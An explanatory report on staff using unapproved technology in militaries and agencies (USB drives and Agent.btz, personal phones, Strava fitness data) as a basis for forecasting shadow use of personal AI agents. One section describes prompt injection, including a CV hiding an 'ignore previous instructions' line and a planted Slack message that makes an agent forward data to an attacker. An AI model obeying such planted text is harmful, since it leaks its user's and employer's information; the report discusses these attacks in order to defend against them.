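# Unsanctioned technology in militaries, agencies and AI laboratories, and what it predicts about personal AI agents

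## Unsanctioned tools, personal agents and forecasting from past cases

Shadow IT is hardware, software or services that staff use for work without the IT department's approval. The practice is about as old as the office computer. In late 1981, employees of BankAmerica were buying personal computers and claiming them as office supplies. The newest form of shadow IT is the personal agent, an AI system that a person sets up to act through their own accounts, files and devices.

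In an invented example, a procurement officer in a defence ministry installs a free agent on her own laptop. During set-up, she chooses to connect her work mailbox, because it has four hundred unread messages. She gives the agent access and tells it to summarise the overnight messages each morning and draft replies to anything urgent. It works the next morning. She has told nobody, and as far as she knows she has broken no rule.

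Her ministry would see this differently, because the company that runs the agent's model now receives the text of official correspondence, and a program that can write in her name reads whatever strangers send her. This is unsanctioned use, meaning the use of a device, app or service for work without the institution's approval or against its rules. The term is a little wider than shadow IT, since it also covers things that few people think of as IT, such as a soldier's running watch.

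### Why staff use tools that nobody approved

Malice plays little part in the use of unsanctioned tools. *Shadow IT*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in July 2023, lists mundane causes: too little storage, no approved messaging or video tool, and a request process that is slow or does not work. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 scientific publications and found much the same. Shortcomings of the official systems and poor understanding between the IT department and the rest of the organisation each came up in 41% of the publications, and slowness of the IT department came up in 21%. About half of the publications drew on interviews, so these percentages reflect what researchers heard about, not how many employees acted for each reason.

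Timing matters more than the 21% suggests, at least for AI. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with senior staff at 27 Australian operators of energy, water and communications services, held between December 2025 and April 2026. Several described planning and budget cycles of four or five years, while anyone could open AI tools on a phone immediately. One manager recalled that staff were already using ChatGPT by the time the policies arrived, and that "the inertia of that has continued".

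Some employees also use unsanctioned tools because they don't know the rules. In one study reviewed by Klotz and colleagues, 80% of employees who violated IT standards did not know they were doing so.

All this suggests offering staff an approved tool that does roughly the same job as the unsanctioned one, but the evidence for this remedy is mixed. Many of the Australian operators had bought such a tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, and their managers thought it lowered the risk, but staff also kept using public chatbots. Another study in the 2019 review found that users and non-users of a shadow system rated the official system as equally useful. Unmet needs may better explain why people start using an outside tool than why they keep using it.

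Managers tend to underestimate the use of unsanctioned tools, partly because of how shadow IT is defined. Klotz and colleagues treat shadow IT as covert, and call a tool business-managed IT once a department tells the IT organisation about it. A chief information officer who counts only the tools she has been told about therefore misses the shadow IT. Punishment makes her count less accurate because, as the NCSC warned, colleagues of the person punished stop talking. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted to using AI against their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it.

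Those respondents were engaging in shadow AI, which is shadow IT in which the unapproved tool is an AI system. Estimates of its prevalence, the share of staff who use it, vary considerably. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reported that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI at work, and that 51% did so every week. Butler (2026), in *Shadow AI in government*, reported 27% among government professionals. Microsoft sells the most common official alternative, so it benefits from a high estimate. Government staff also have more reason than most to hide their use. The true figure for a ministry could be well above 27%, but neither survey is enough to determine it.

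### What a personal agent does

Software developers argued for years over the meaning of "agent". Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can only write text by itself, so the agent program around it supplies the tools.

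On the procurement officer's laptop, the loop would run roughly as follows. The program sends the model her instruction and a list of available actions: list messages, open a message, save a draft, send. The model returns a request to list the unread mail. The program carries out the request and adds the result, forty subject lines, to the conversation. The model then returns a request to open the first message. The cycle repeats, without the officer approving any step, until the model writes the summary and stops.

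The program gets into the mailbox through delegated access, which is permission, such as a login token, for software to act in a user's account without the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out the standard usually used for this. Traditionally, a person who wanted an outside service to fetch something from her account gave it her password. The service stored the password and could reach everything it opened until she changed it. Under the standard, she logs in with the account provider, which issues the service a token with a defined scope and lifetime. In Hardt's example, a printing service can fetch a user's stored photos without learning her password.

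That is a real improvement, but it also makes it very easy to grant a lot of access. A second token, the refresh token, lets the software renew its access when it expires, so an agent can still be reading mail weeks after the user approved it. The scope depends on what the software requests and what the user accepts, and an agent is more useful when it has access to more. OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent that spread fastest in early 2026, needs account credentials, local files and third-party plugins to work on its user's behalf, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of permissions that are too broad. The agencies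 advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

### Instructions from strangers

Reading mail exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which an AI system treats text placed in an email, web page or file as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the NCSC in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The model may well comply, because it receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's text as one run of words and predicts what follows, with no internal boundary between instructions and data.

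Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older, related attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, by marking form input so that the database never executes it. David C doubts that anything similar will ever fully work for language models. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training models to give less weight to instructions in outside text, or by labeling that text as data. He would rather they assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what the system can do when one does. He quotes a rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

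Anyone who has the procurement officer's address can write to her agent. Under the rule, an agent that reads a stranger's email should have no more power over her account than the stranger has, so it could not open her files or send replies while reading it. That would prevent it from drafting replies based on her other correspondence, which is why she installed it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a user who asks the agent to summarise recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. A planted message could make the agent forward the summary to a channel the attacker chooses while the visible result looks normal. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) points out that an attacker who manages to alter the files that hold an agent's memory and settings changes how it behaves from then on.

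An ordinary chatbot can leak only what someone types, pastes or uploads. One of the Australian operators found from its logs that staff were uploading "a huge volume of documents" to ChatGPT, but a person still chose each document. The owner of an agent gives it access to a mailbox once, and that access covers mail that has not yet arrived, written by people who never agreed to it. A chatbot that its user has linked to a mailbox also counts as an agent here, because the definition depends on access, not brand name.

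Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no such agents. Managers at 26 of the 27 operators described shadow AI as widespread, but most of it was people chatting with a model. A few said staff had built their own systems in which a model answers from a store of documents, but none described these as agents. This is weak evidence that such agents are rare, because OpenClaw was only months old during the interviews and managers reported what their monitoring showed them. Canale and Soulis argue that office controls can detect staff visiting a chatbot's website, but that an agent runs on the user's own machine and its traffic looks like that of much other software. They cite a security vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which about half of the developers had installed at least one connector of the kind that gives agents tools. Developers adopt such things early, and the vendor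 sells detection products. Even so, the two findings are easier to reconcile if the managers missed some agent use.

### Kinds of information, kinds of network

How much this matters depends on what information the agent can access. Public information is whatever an institution has released or cleared for release. Non-public information is official information that has not been cleared. It ranges from routine internal data, such as a duty roster or a draft budget, to classified material, which a government has formally marked because its disclosure could damage national security. At AI laboratories, non-public information is mostly unreleased models, source code and research plans.

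Where people handle the information matters as much. An office network belongs to the employer and connects to the internet, so staff can receive outside mail on it and the employer can log and block traffic. The employer normally can't see what runs on an employee's personal device. Many institutions have a "bring your own device" (BYOD) policy, which lets staff reach work systems from devices they own. The NCSC distinguishes BYOD from shadow IT because, under an effective policy, the organisation keeps some control over its data on the device. A classified network carries secret material and is kept separate from the internet.

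An agent that depends on a model in a company's data centre cannot run on a classified network, because its requests cannot leave the network. Some models run entirely on one computer, but somebody would have to carry the software in. So an agent is most likely to reach classified material after a person has moved the material off the network, by copying it to a drive, photographing a screen or retyping it into an email. Non-public information on office networks is not isolated in this way. The procurement officer may have had permission to read her mail from her own laptop, in which case only the agent was unapproved.

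### Estimating from past cases

Nobody has yet counted the people in ministries, armed forces or AI laboratories who have done what she did. Reference-class forecasting is one way to estimate how soon and how widely others will do the same. The forecaster picks a class of similar past cases, records the same facts about each, and takes the spread of outcomes as the starting estimate, and only then adjusts for what is different this time. The order matters because people who begin with the details of the new case tend to forget how similar cases turned out.

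For personal agents the natural class is consumer technology that staff in sensitive institutions used before anyone approved it, or after someone had forbidden it: USB drives, personal phones, fitness trackers, messaging apps, chatbots. A five-date record makes these comparable. The dates are:

1. tool available: when an ordinary person could first get it;
2. first known use inside: the earliest documented use by staff of the institution;
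3. first public harm: the first leak, loss or exposure that became public;
4. first specific rule: the first rule that addressed this tool, as opposed to a general duty of care;
5. first known breach after the rule: the first documented case of staff using the tool in a way the rule forbade.

The gap between the first two dates measures how fast a tool gets in. The gap between the third and fourth measures how fast the institution reacts, and it is negative where the rule came before the harm. The fifth date helps show whether the rule held, but a blank there is hard to interpret. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after it found that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. If no later breach of such a ban comes to light, staff may have obeyed it, or they may have switched to using the tools on their own phones.

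Agents take more effort to set up than a chatbot, which should slow their adoption. But they also save more work once they are running, and staff are already used to handing text to AI, which should speed it up.

The main weakness of the method is that cases become known mostly through leaks. Suppose that staff at 90 of 100 institutions use some tool, and that three of the 90 suffer a leak that reaches the newspapers. Someone who works from newspapers would find three institutions where staff used the tool, all of them harmed, and might conclude that use nearly always ends in harm, when the real rate is about 3%. She would also have no way to know that staff used the tool at 90 institutions rather than three. Published statistics can have the same flaw. Canale and Soulis cite IBM's finding that one organisation in five had a breach involving shadow AI, but IBM's sample included only organisations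 that had suffered breaches.

The Australian interviews describe unsanctioned use that usually goes unrecorded. Such use was widespread at nearly every operator, but none reported a major incident, so none would have appeared on a list of scandals. There were smaller incidents, including the upload of code that contained personal information, and one operator's data-loss software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. BankAmerica's case was milder still. Its purchasing department noticed the bills for personal computers in the summer of 1982, and the bank responded by giving small computers a budget.

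A set of leaks therefore overstates the average harm per use and understates how many people use the tool. It also omits tools that staff tried and dropped, so the next tool looks more certain to spread than it is. The dates are more reliable than the rates, but the first known use is seldom the first use, so a tool usually reaches an institution sooner after its release than the record shows.

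## USB drives and personal phones on military networks

USB flash drives went on sale in 2000. By 2008, American officers in Iraq and Afghanistan relied on them to download combat imagery and share after-action reports. Like the personal computers at BankAmerica, the drives became an ordinary part of the job before headquarters paid them much attention.

### How Agent.btz got in

The US government moves secret material over a network called SIPRNet and top-secret material over another called JWICS. Both have almost no connection to the public internet, so malicious software that spreads through email or websites should not reach them. In October 2008, however, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) noticed that something on SIPRNet was trying to send signals out. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, reconstructed the episode from interviews with two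 dozen officials and others who knew of the operation. The source was Agent.btz, a worm (malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next), which had also reached JWICS. It had circulated on the internet for months without alarming anyone, and in June it had turned up on the military computers of a NATO government.

When someone plugged a clean drive into an infected computer, the worm copied itself to the drive and added a small file naming the program to start. At the time, a Windows feature called autorun started that program as soon as a user connected the drive. The next computer therefore ran the worm without anyone opening a file, and it infected every drive later plugged into it. Once installed, the worm sent out requests for instructions on which files to collect and where to send them.

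Nobody established how the worm first reached a classified machine. Officials told Nakashima that someone in Afghanistan, where infections were most common, had probably used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified computer. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, wrote in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the worm on a drive, which someone then inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. In *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (2010), Shachtman reported that officers from the cleanup doubted Lynn's account. The security company Symantec had rated the worm's parent family a "Very Low" risk in 2007, and Shachtman asked why a spy service would launch so weak an attack. Lynn replied that this supported his point, because even a crude worm had compromised the networks. In both accounts, the worm reached the isolated networks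 because someone carried it in on a drive.

### The cleanup

The military called its response Operation Buckshot Yankee. Since the worm kept requesting instructions, the NSA team wrote a reply that shut it down, and tested the reply on a server the day after briefing the Pentagon's leaders. Technicians still had to take infected machines offline, clean them and reformat their hard drives. The whole effort took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, head of Strategic Command, which then had a central role in defending military networks, asked how many computers were on them and could not get an answer in over a month. Investigators retrieved thousands of drives, many of them infected, but never identified the one that started the infection.

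Most of the documented harm was the cleanup itself. Officials told Nakashima they had no evidence that the worm had ever reached its controllers or sent them a document, though one officer told Shachtman it was never clear what had got out. The worm got onto the classified networks despite their isolation, but that isolation probably stopped it from sending data out, because the worm had almost no route back to the internet.

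### The ban on removable media

In November 2008 Strategic Command banned removable media throughout the Defense Department. Shachtman (2008), in *Under Worm Assault, Military Bans Disks, USB Drives*, reported the order on 19 November from an internal Army email. The ban covered thumb drives, CDs, flash cards and all other removable storage, on both secret and unclassified networks. IEEE Spectrum's *DoD Confirms Flash Drive Breached its IT Security in 2008* also lists digital cameras, handheld computers and printers. Officers in the field objected strongly because many had no equally convenient way to move imagery.

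New infections subsided in early 2009, a few months after the order. The ban very likely contributed, because the worm spread on USB drives. But technicians were also cleaning machines and shutting the worm down over the same months, so the timing doesn't show how much of the decline was due to the ban. Infection counts would not show this either, because Strategic Command did not know how many computers it had.

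Strategic Command partly lifted the ban on 12 February 2010, after fifteen months. Under the new order, staff could use only drives that the government had bought and inventoried, and only for essential missions (Garamone, 2010, *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans*). Personally owned drives remained forbidden on every Defense Department computer. Units in Afghanistan were to be the first to receive kits of scanning hardware and software, and random audits would check users and drives. Inside Defense reported that the order applied to unclassified, secret and top-secret networks.

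Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, Strategic Command's deputy commander, attributed the change to the new safeguards. *To USB or not to USB* (Washington Technology, 2010) repeated Wired's explanation that the command lacked the support to enforce a ban indefinitely. Both explanations may be true. Mauney also expected some commanders to keep the drives forbidden because their staff had learned to move information in other ways. The Army kept its ban for the time being (Army News Service, 2010), and so did the Air Force. *Thumb drives, flash media still prohibited on Air Force network* (Hoggatt, 2010) quoted an Air Force colonel who stressed that airmen would not be free to buy their own drives even once a policy was ready. Some of the force could evidently manage without the drives, which weakens the claim that they were indispensable.

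The same year, WikiLeaks published a vast number of documents that Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, had copied to disc from a classified network. emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks*, a blog post about Nakashima's article, notes that Manning had allegedly taken entire databases out on removable media, which the military had supposedly restricted. It is unclear whether Manning broke the ban. The 2008 email had listed CDs, but by February 2010 officials were describing a ban on thumb drives and flash cards, and staff may no longer have thought it covered discs.

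Strategic Command had designed its order to keep malicious code out. The order did much less to stop someone with legitimate access from removing files, which is how the far larger loss of secrets happened. So harm from infected drives probably fell after 2008, but total harm from removable media did not.

### What people do with a drive they find

Agent.btz shows what one careless act can do, but not how common such acts are. Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues measured this directly in *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*. In April 2015 they left 297 drives around the University of Illinois campus, outdoors and in car parks, corridors, classrooms and common areas. Student helpers pretended to tie their shoelaces, checked whether anyone had noticed, and dropped a drive. Each drive held web pages disguised as ordinary documents and photographs. Opening one made the computer fetch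 an image from the researchers' server, which recorded the time. The pages ran no code on anyone's machine.

People took 290 of the drives (98%) and opened at least one file on 135 of them (45%). The share they plugged in lies between those figures, since a person could connect a drive without opening a file. The first connection came within six minutes, and the median time to connection was 6.9 hours. At the 45% rate, an attacker who scattered five drives would have about a 95% chance that someone opened a file on at least one, if the finders acted independently.

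Labels meant to tempt people made little difference. Finders opened files on 50% of the drives marked "confidential" and 45% of those with no label. The rate was 29% for drives with a return address, though the samples were too small to be sure of the drop. A drop would fit the motives finders reported. Of those who answered a survey, 68% said they had connected the drive to look for its owner, and 18% said they were curious. But where a drive held both a CV and holiday photos, nearly half opened a photo first. Two-thirds took no precautions, and a few protected their own computers by using an old one they could risk or one of the university's.

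The subjects were university students and staff who had no orders about drives, so the experiment cannot show how often soldiers disobey a ban. It does show that people are strongly inclined to plug in drives they find, often because they want to help. A desk for handing in lost drives might therefore achieve more than another warning about spies.

Software can also remove part of the danger, even for people who ignore the rules. By the time of the experiment, Windows no longer ran programs automatically from a USB drive, which closed the route Agent.btz had used. The protection is incomplete, because an attacker can reprogram a drive to act as a keyboard and type commands, as researchers showed in 2014.

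### Working from home in 2020

The military had time to get used to working without thumb drives, but it had almost no time to adjust when the pandemic sent most of its office staff home in March 2020. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Access to Department of Defense Information Technology and Communications* (2021) is unusually useful because it draws on a survey of what staff had done, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, invited 269,282 military and civilian staff to complete the survey in August 2020, and 56,057 replied.

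Among those who answered the question, 6,906 people, or 15%, said they had used a tool that their part of the department did not provide, most commonly a commercial video service such as Zoom. This gives an estimate of prevalence, which the worm case lacks, but it is an imprecise measure of unsanctioned use. Some of these respondents had joined services hosted by contractors or other agencies, and some had followed a supervisor's instruction. Only a fifth of those invited replied, and people may be reluctant to admit breaking rules to an inspector general, so the true share could be higher or lower than 15%.

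Personal equipment was much more common. Of the 48,228 people who had worked from home, half had used their own mobile phone for official business and 19% had used their own laptop or computer. The Inspector General asked why they used personal equipment of any kind, including monitors and headsets. About 63% said nobody had issued them official equipment, about 36% said their own was more convenient, and about 22% said their component allowed it.

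Surprisingly, 65% of the people who used an outside video service said that their component had given them every application they needed. The most common complaint was that official computers or networks were too slow, followed by the difficulty of collaborating on them. Supplying a tool is evidently not enough if it works badly, and a manager who checked only whether staff had an approved video application would have missed the problem.

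The department had tested its systems less than its plans required. It then bought equipment, expanded its networks and introduced a temporary version of Microsoft Teams. By August, 52% of respondents who used the network remotely reported no trouble connecting, up from 36% in the first two weeks. The improvement probably made people less tempted to use outside tools, but respondents were asked about those tools only once, for the whole period, so the survey can't show whether their use declined.

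The Inspector General did not report a leak from these tools, but reasonably warned that unauthorised applications and poorly secured devices raised the risk of exposing sensitive information. A companion audit, which HSToday summarised, found lapses in the official arrangements too. Army, Navy and Air Force staff were working from home without approved agreements or the required training, partly because supervisors did not know their responsibilities.

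### A work phone inside a personal phone

Part-time soldiers had the most trouble with the Army's new email service, Army 365. The National Guard and Army Reserve were short of government computers, yet the service at first blocked downloads and attachments for anyone outside a government network. Some soldiers had to travel to an armory to sign a PDF. *In change, Army to allow file downloads for Army 365 email* (Winkie, 2022) reports that the Army allowed downloads to personal devices after months of complaints. This solved the soldiers' problem, but it also let them store official documents on computers the Army did not control.

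The Army's bring-your-own-device (BYOD) programme was an attempt to give soldiers the convenience of using their own phones without leaving Army documents on them. In July 2022 the Army began a pilot of an app called Hypori Halo, which the Department of the Air Force also uses. A soldier who opens it on her own phone sees the screen of a virtual Android phone running on a server in a government cloud. When she taps an email, the app sends the tap to the server, the virtual phone opens the email there, and the server sends back an encrypted picture of the result. The message and its attachments are never stored on her phone, so anyone who finds it if she loses it will find no Army files. The government also doesn't need to seize the phone after a leak, and it cannot see her private data. For laptops, the Army offers Azure Virtual Desktop, a Microsoft service that works the same way with a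 Windows computer in the cloud.

The screen remains exposed, since anyone can photograph it and spyware that records the phone's display might capture it too. A personal agent that can read only the phone's files will find no Army mail, but one that can see the screen and tap on it might be able to operate the app like its owner, unless the app prevents this.

Enrolment has grown from a small base. The Army planned to extend the programme to about 20,000 people, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Scales Up Its Bring Your Own Device Program to More Soldiers*. The U.S. Army's *BYOD brings personal devices to the Army network* (2024) quotes a general who put the number at almost 25,000 in August 2023. A year later the vendor, Hypori, reported 50,000 users and a $12 million contract to renew and expand the service. That is $240 per user over a contract length the company did not give. The Army,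 Guard and Reserve together have close to a million soldiers, so at most about one in twenty had the app. The Air Force has expanded its use of the app to 17,000 people, according to BriefGlance's *DAF Expands Secure Mobile Access with Hypori for 17,000 Personnel*.

Once the app was in place, the Army blocked the easier direct access to Army 365 from the ordinary internet. From 10 June 2024, people working remotely had to go through a virtual phone or desktop (Archer, 2024, *Army implements enhanced security measures for data*). Major General Chris Eubank said in an interview that the purpose was to leave nothing on the device when users disconnect (ExecutiveGov, *Maj. Gen. Chris Eubank*).

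The change went badly for some of the people who most needed the service. In Breaking Defense's *Army's new virtual desktop meant real-world problems for some Guard, Reserve users*, Guard and Reserve soldiers said the Army had sent its warnings to official mailboxes they seldom opened. They had to confirm their military email address to register for the new system, but some could no longer access that email. Major Jim Perkins, a reservist, said people had resorted to "wild workarounds". Another reservist said colleagues were texting screenshots and using commercial apps, and concluded that the Army had made itself less secure.

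This evidence comes from a handful of interviews and LinkedIn posts, and the command that runs the network reported a sharp rise in enrolment after it announced the block. Both could be true if most users moved to the approved system and some fell back on text messages. Nobody has published a count of leaks or compromised accounts before and after the block. The description of Hypori's product as "proven secure" is the vendor's own. For everyone who uses it, the design does prevent official files from being left on a lost or infected phone. Whether total harm fell depends on how many others kept using workarounds.

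The Army has since moved further towards personal devices, which staff used in 2020 because nobody had issued them anything else. In May 2026 it made personal phones the preferred way to connect and told commands to hand in the mobile phones it had issued under an older programme (U.S. Army, 2026). A soldier who wants a government phone now needs approval from a general or a senior civilian.

### The five-date records

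| | USB drives | Personal phones and laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Tool available | 2000 | 2007, counting from the first iPhone; laptops much earlier |
| First known use inside | By 2008, and almost certainly years before | March to August 2020 for improvised telework, though some use was permitted and earlier use is likely |
| First public harm | November 2008, when the press reported the worm | None documented; the DoD Inspector General reported a risk |
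| First specific rule | November 2008, the ban on removable media | By August 2020, telework guidance on personal equipment; June 2024, the Army's block on direct access |
| First known breach after the rule | By 2010, Manning's copying to disc, if the ban still covered discs | June or July 2024, screenshots sent by text, as soldiers told Breaking Defense |

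## Fitness trackers that showed where soldiers were

USB drives and personal phones put military information at risk because people copied official files onto them. Running watches hold no official files, but outsiders have used workouts posted on Strava, an app where runners and cyclists record and compare their exercise, to find military bases, track presidents' movements and work out when nuclear submarines were on patrol.

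### How a map of jogging routes revealed bases

A GPS watch or phone records its owner's position throughout a run, and a fitness app uploads the route. In late 2017 Strava combined its users' routes into a public heatmap of the world, on which more heavily used paths glowed brighter. The map drew on over a billion activities and 13 trillion GPS points. Strava left out workouts that users had marked private and areas they had hidden.

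In a war zone, almost the only people wearing expensive fitness trackers are soldiers and aid workers, as Meyer (2018) explained in *How a Fitness Tracking App Exposed U.S. Military Secrets*. The map was dark there except around the bases, whereas in a city nobody could have picked out a soldier's jog from everyone else's. A single jog around the edge of a camp reveals very little, but where troops ran laps of the perimeter, their routes showed its outline.

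On 27 January 2018 Nathan Ruser, a 20-year-old Australian student, wrote on Twitter that US bases were "clearly identifiable and mappable". Journalists checked the map for bases they knew about in Iraq and Somalia, then found others that were not widely known, including one in Niger. The map had been public for months, so a foreign intelligence service could have noticed the same thing earlier.

Strava replied, correctly, that the map was aggregated and anonymised. Anonymity protects a person's name, but the secret here was that a group of people was in a particular place, and each extra runner made that place easier to see.

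*Information Environment* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, calls each such trace a digital footprint and the assembled picture a digital profile. A profile can reveal classified facts even when no footprint in it is sensitive. Rules that restrict only individually secret items will miss this. A personal agent that reads years of routine email raises the same problem, because anyone who obtains its notes gets the assembled profile.

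The Pentagon had helped create the problem by giving its staff thousands of Fitbit trackers to combat obesity. Meyer could not establish what rules, if any, came with them. Many of the soldiers on the map were therefore probably not using unsanctioned technology.

### What the Pentagon ordered

Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed the Department of Defense's *Use of Geolocation-Capable Devices, Applications, and Services* (2018) on 3 August, just over six months after Ruser's post. The order prohibited personnel from using geolocation features on personal and government-issued devices, apps and services in "operational areas", which in practice meant wherever troops were deployed. The ban applied off duty too, because it depended on where people were.

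*New DoD policy bars GPS-enabled devices in deployed settings* (Garamone, 2018) reported that deployed troops would have to "ditch" their devices. *Pentagon restricts use of fitness trackers, other devices* (Baldor, 2018) pointed out that the order did not go that far. A soldier could keep her watch if she turned off the GPS, and a sergeant could not easily tell by looking at it whether the GPS was off. Shanahan required training but did not set up any way of checking compliance.

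He also left many decisions to commanders. The combatant commanders, who run operations in each region, could allow geolocation on personal devices after a formal threat survey, and on government devices where the mission required it. Outside operational areas there was no general ban. The heads of the department's components were to consider the risks, and commanders "should" sort places and operations into tiers of sensitivity. The restrictions at a base in Germany or Virginia therefore depended on its own chain of command.

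### Disclosures where no rule applied

The heatmap showed places, but other features of fitness apps made it possible to identify people. In July 2018, users' data from Polar Flow, a rival app, was found to be enough to identify military and intelligence personnel, according to *Online Maps Reveal Sensitive Information on U.S. Military Bases* (Crowe, 2026). This was a month before the order, so it is not evidence that the order failed.

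The French newspaper Le Monde developed the most productive method for its StravaLeaks series, which began in 2024. Strava shows users who else has run where they ran. The reporters Sébastien Bourdon and Antoine Schirer posted fake runs in places where hardly anyone but their targets would exercise, such as the grounds near President Macron's weekend house. GIJN's *Running Into Open Secrets*, a guide for investigative journalists, describes how the reporters then mapped everything each runner had posted and compared it with news of the president's trips. To find US Secret Service agents, they started from the agency's training ground in Maryland, collected 150 profiles and narrowed them to 26 agents.

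Reporters also identified 12 French and six Russian bodyguards, according to Computing's *World leaders’ locations exposed through Strava running app*. The guards' runs showed that Macron had spent a weekend in Honfleur in 2021 that was not on his official schedule. Reporters who knew a guard's Strava profile could use it to predict where a president would stay.

The American agents may not have broken any rule. The Secret Service told Le Monde that staff could not use personal devices on duty during protective assignments, but it did not prohibit "personal use of social media off-duty" (Fortune, 2024). An agent could therefore go for a run near the president's hotel before her shift and post it. Shanahan's order did not cover her either, because the Secret Service is not part of the Defense Department.

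Sweden had the same problem in 2025, seven years after the heatmap had made the danger widely known. The newspaper Dagens Nyheter examined over 1,400 activities posted by seven of Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson's bodyguards. At least 35 matched his movements, and they revealed his private address and travel routes. Watches of Espionage's *Smartwatch Hack*, which relayed the findings, mentions no rule that the guards had broken. The Swedish Security Service opened an internal investigation and began reviewing its procedures.

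### Disclosures that broke a rule

Île Longue, near Brest, is the home port of France's nuclear missile submarines. In January 2025 Le Monde reported that more than 450 Strava users had been active there over ten years. Ukrainska Pravda's *Secret data on submarines accidentally disclosed through Strava jogging app in France* (2025) says many used their real names. According to NDTV, three officers all stopped posting on 3 February of an earlier year and resumed on 25 March, so the reporters concluded that they had been on patrol together.

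Militarnyi's *French submariners accidentally disclosed patrol data via Strava* notes that the base already barred phones and other devices from most of the site. But smartwatches got past the phone checkpoints at the entrance, according to the5krunner's *Strava* (2026), so runs inside the restricted part were probably breaches. The rule also did not address the seven-week gap in a submariner's record that revealed the patrol. A submariner who obeyed the rule and ran only in town would still have left that gap.

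The clearest breach came on 13 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. A French naval officer in the Mediterranean used a fitness app to record a seven-kilometre run aboard either the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle or one of its escorts. Le Monde located the run and then found the carrier in a satellite image from the same day. French naval commanders restrict connected devices according to the level of threat, and a military spokesman told the Associated Press (2026) that the officer's use of the app did not comply with the rules. The damage was limited because the deployment was public and the admiral had briefed journalists by video the same day, but Le Monde added the ship's position in nearly real time.

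American troops broke Shanahan's order on a larger scale. In August, *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava* (Slayton, 2026) reported that Sky News had found more than 1,300 people who had logged Strava workouts at military sites in the Middle East. At least one of them was a contractor, and we can't work out what share of people at those sites logged workouts without knowing how many served there. Some of the workouts may also have been allowed, because commanders could grant exemptions.

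The rules were much tighter after the war began. U.S. Central Command (2026), which runs American operations in the region, told Senator Ron Wyden that it had issued a geolocation policy in December 2025 with restrictions that tightened as the threat level rose. The strictest took effect on 28 February 2026. At Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, runs stopped appearing in March, perhaps because of the stricter rule or because people jogged less under missile attack. They returned in April, concentrated around the barracks, so any compliance was temporary.

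Nobody documented a breach of the 2018 order for nearly eight years, but that is weak evidence that troops obeyed it. The reporters found these runs because they looked for them. Any soldiers who ran with GPS in Iraq in 2020 would have come to public attention only if someone had looked then.

### Whether anyone was hurt

In July 2026 Iran struck the housing at Muwaffaq Salti and killed three soldiers. Strava users at the base had been revealing where people lived and exercised, but nobody has shown that Iran used their data, and it had other sources. Crowe quotes a Bellingcat investigation which found that Google Maps labelled accommodation, headquarters and fuel points on US bases, and reports that Russia had supplied satellite imagery. The commander of Central Command warned troops that Iran was using their phone footage to judge its strikes.

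The killing of Stanislav Rzhitsky in 2023 is more closely connected to the app, though the connection is still unproven. Rzhitsky, a former Russian submarine commander accused of a missile attack that killed 23 Ukrainian civilians, was shot dead in Krasnodar on one of his regular runs, which he had been posting publicly on Strava. Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, "liked" the last one a few hours later but denied that his department was responsible for the killing.

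The evidence of harm is firmer for location data that people never chose to post. Ordinary phone apps collect their users' locations for advertising, and data brokers buy and resell this data. In 2024 journalists obtained a free sample from a broker and found 12,313 devices that had spent time at or near 11 military sites in Germany. Sherman (2025) told the Senate in *Protecting U.S. National Security and U.S. Personnel from Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* that his team had bought health, financial and contact data on thousands of serving American troops for as little as $0.12 each, including some data only on people at special forces bases.

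In April 2026 Central Command confirmed that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using location data to target or watch its personnel. Satter (2026), in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*, noted that the command gave no further details, so it is unclear whether any attack succeeded because of the data. Lawmakers called it the first official confirmation of such targeting in an active war zone. Much of this data is collected without soldiers doing anything they would recognise as using geolocation, so it is hard to prevent the collection by telling them not to use it.

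### What the government's auditors found

GAO completed its report in October 2025 and released it in November. Its investigators tried the method themselves, starting from a press release that named and pictured a soldier who had finished sniper training. They found the soldier's date of birth and photographs of family members. They also worked out how someone could combine press releases, relatives' posts and ship-tracking websites to project an aircraft carrier's route. That scenario was hypothetical, but Le Monde's discovery of the Charles de Gaulle five months later showed that it was realistic.

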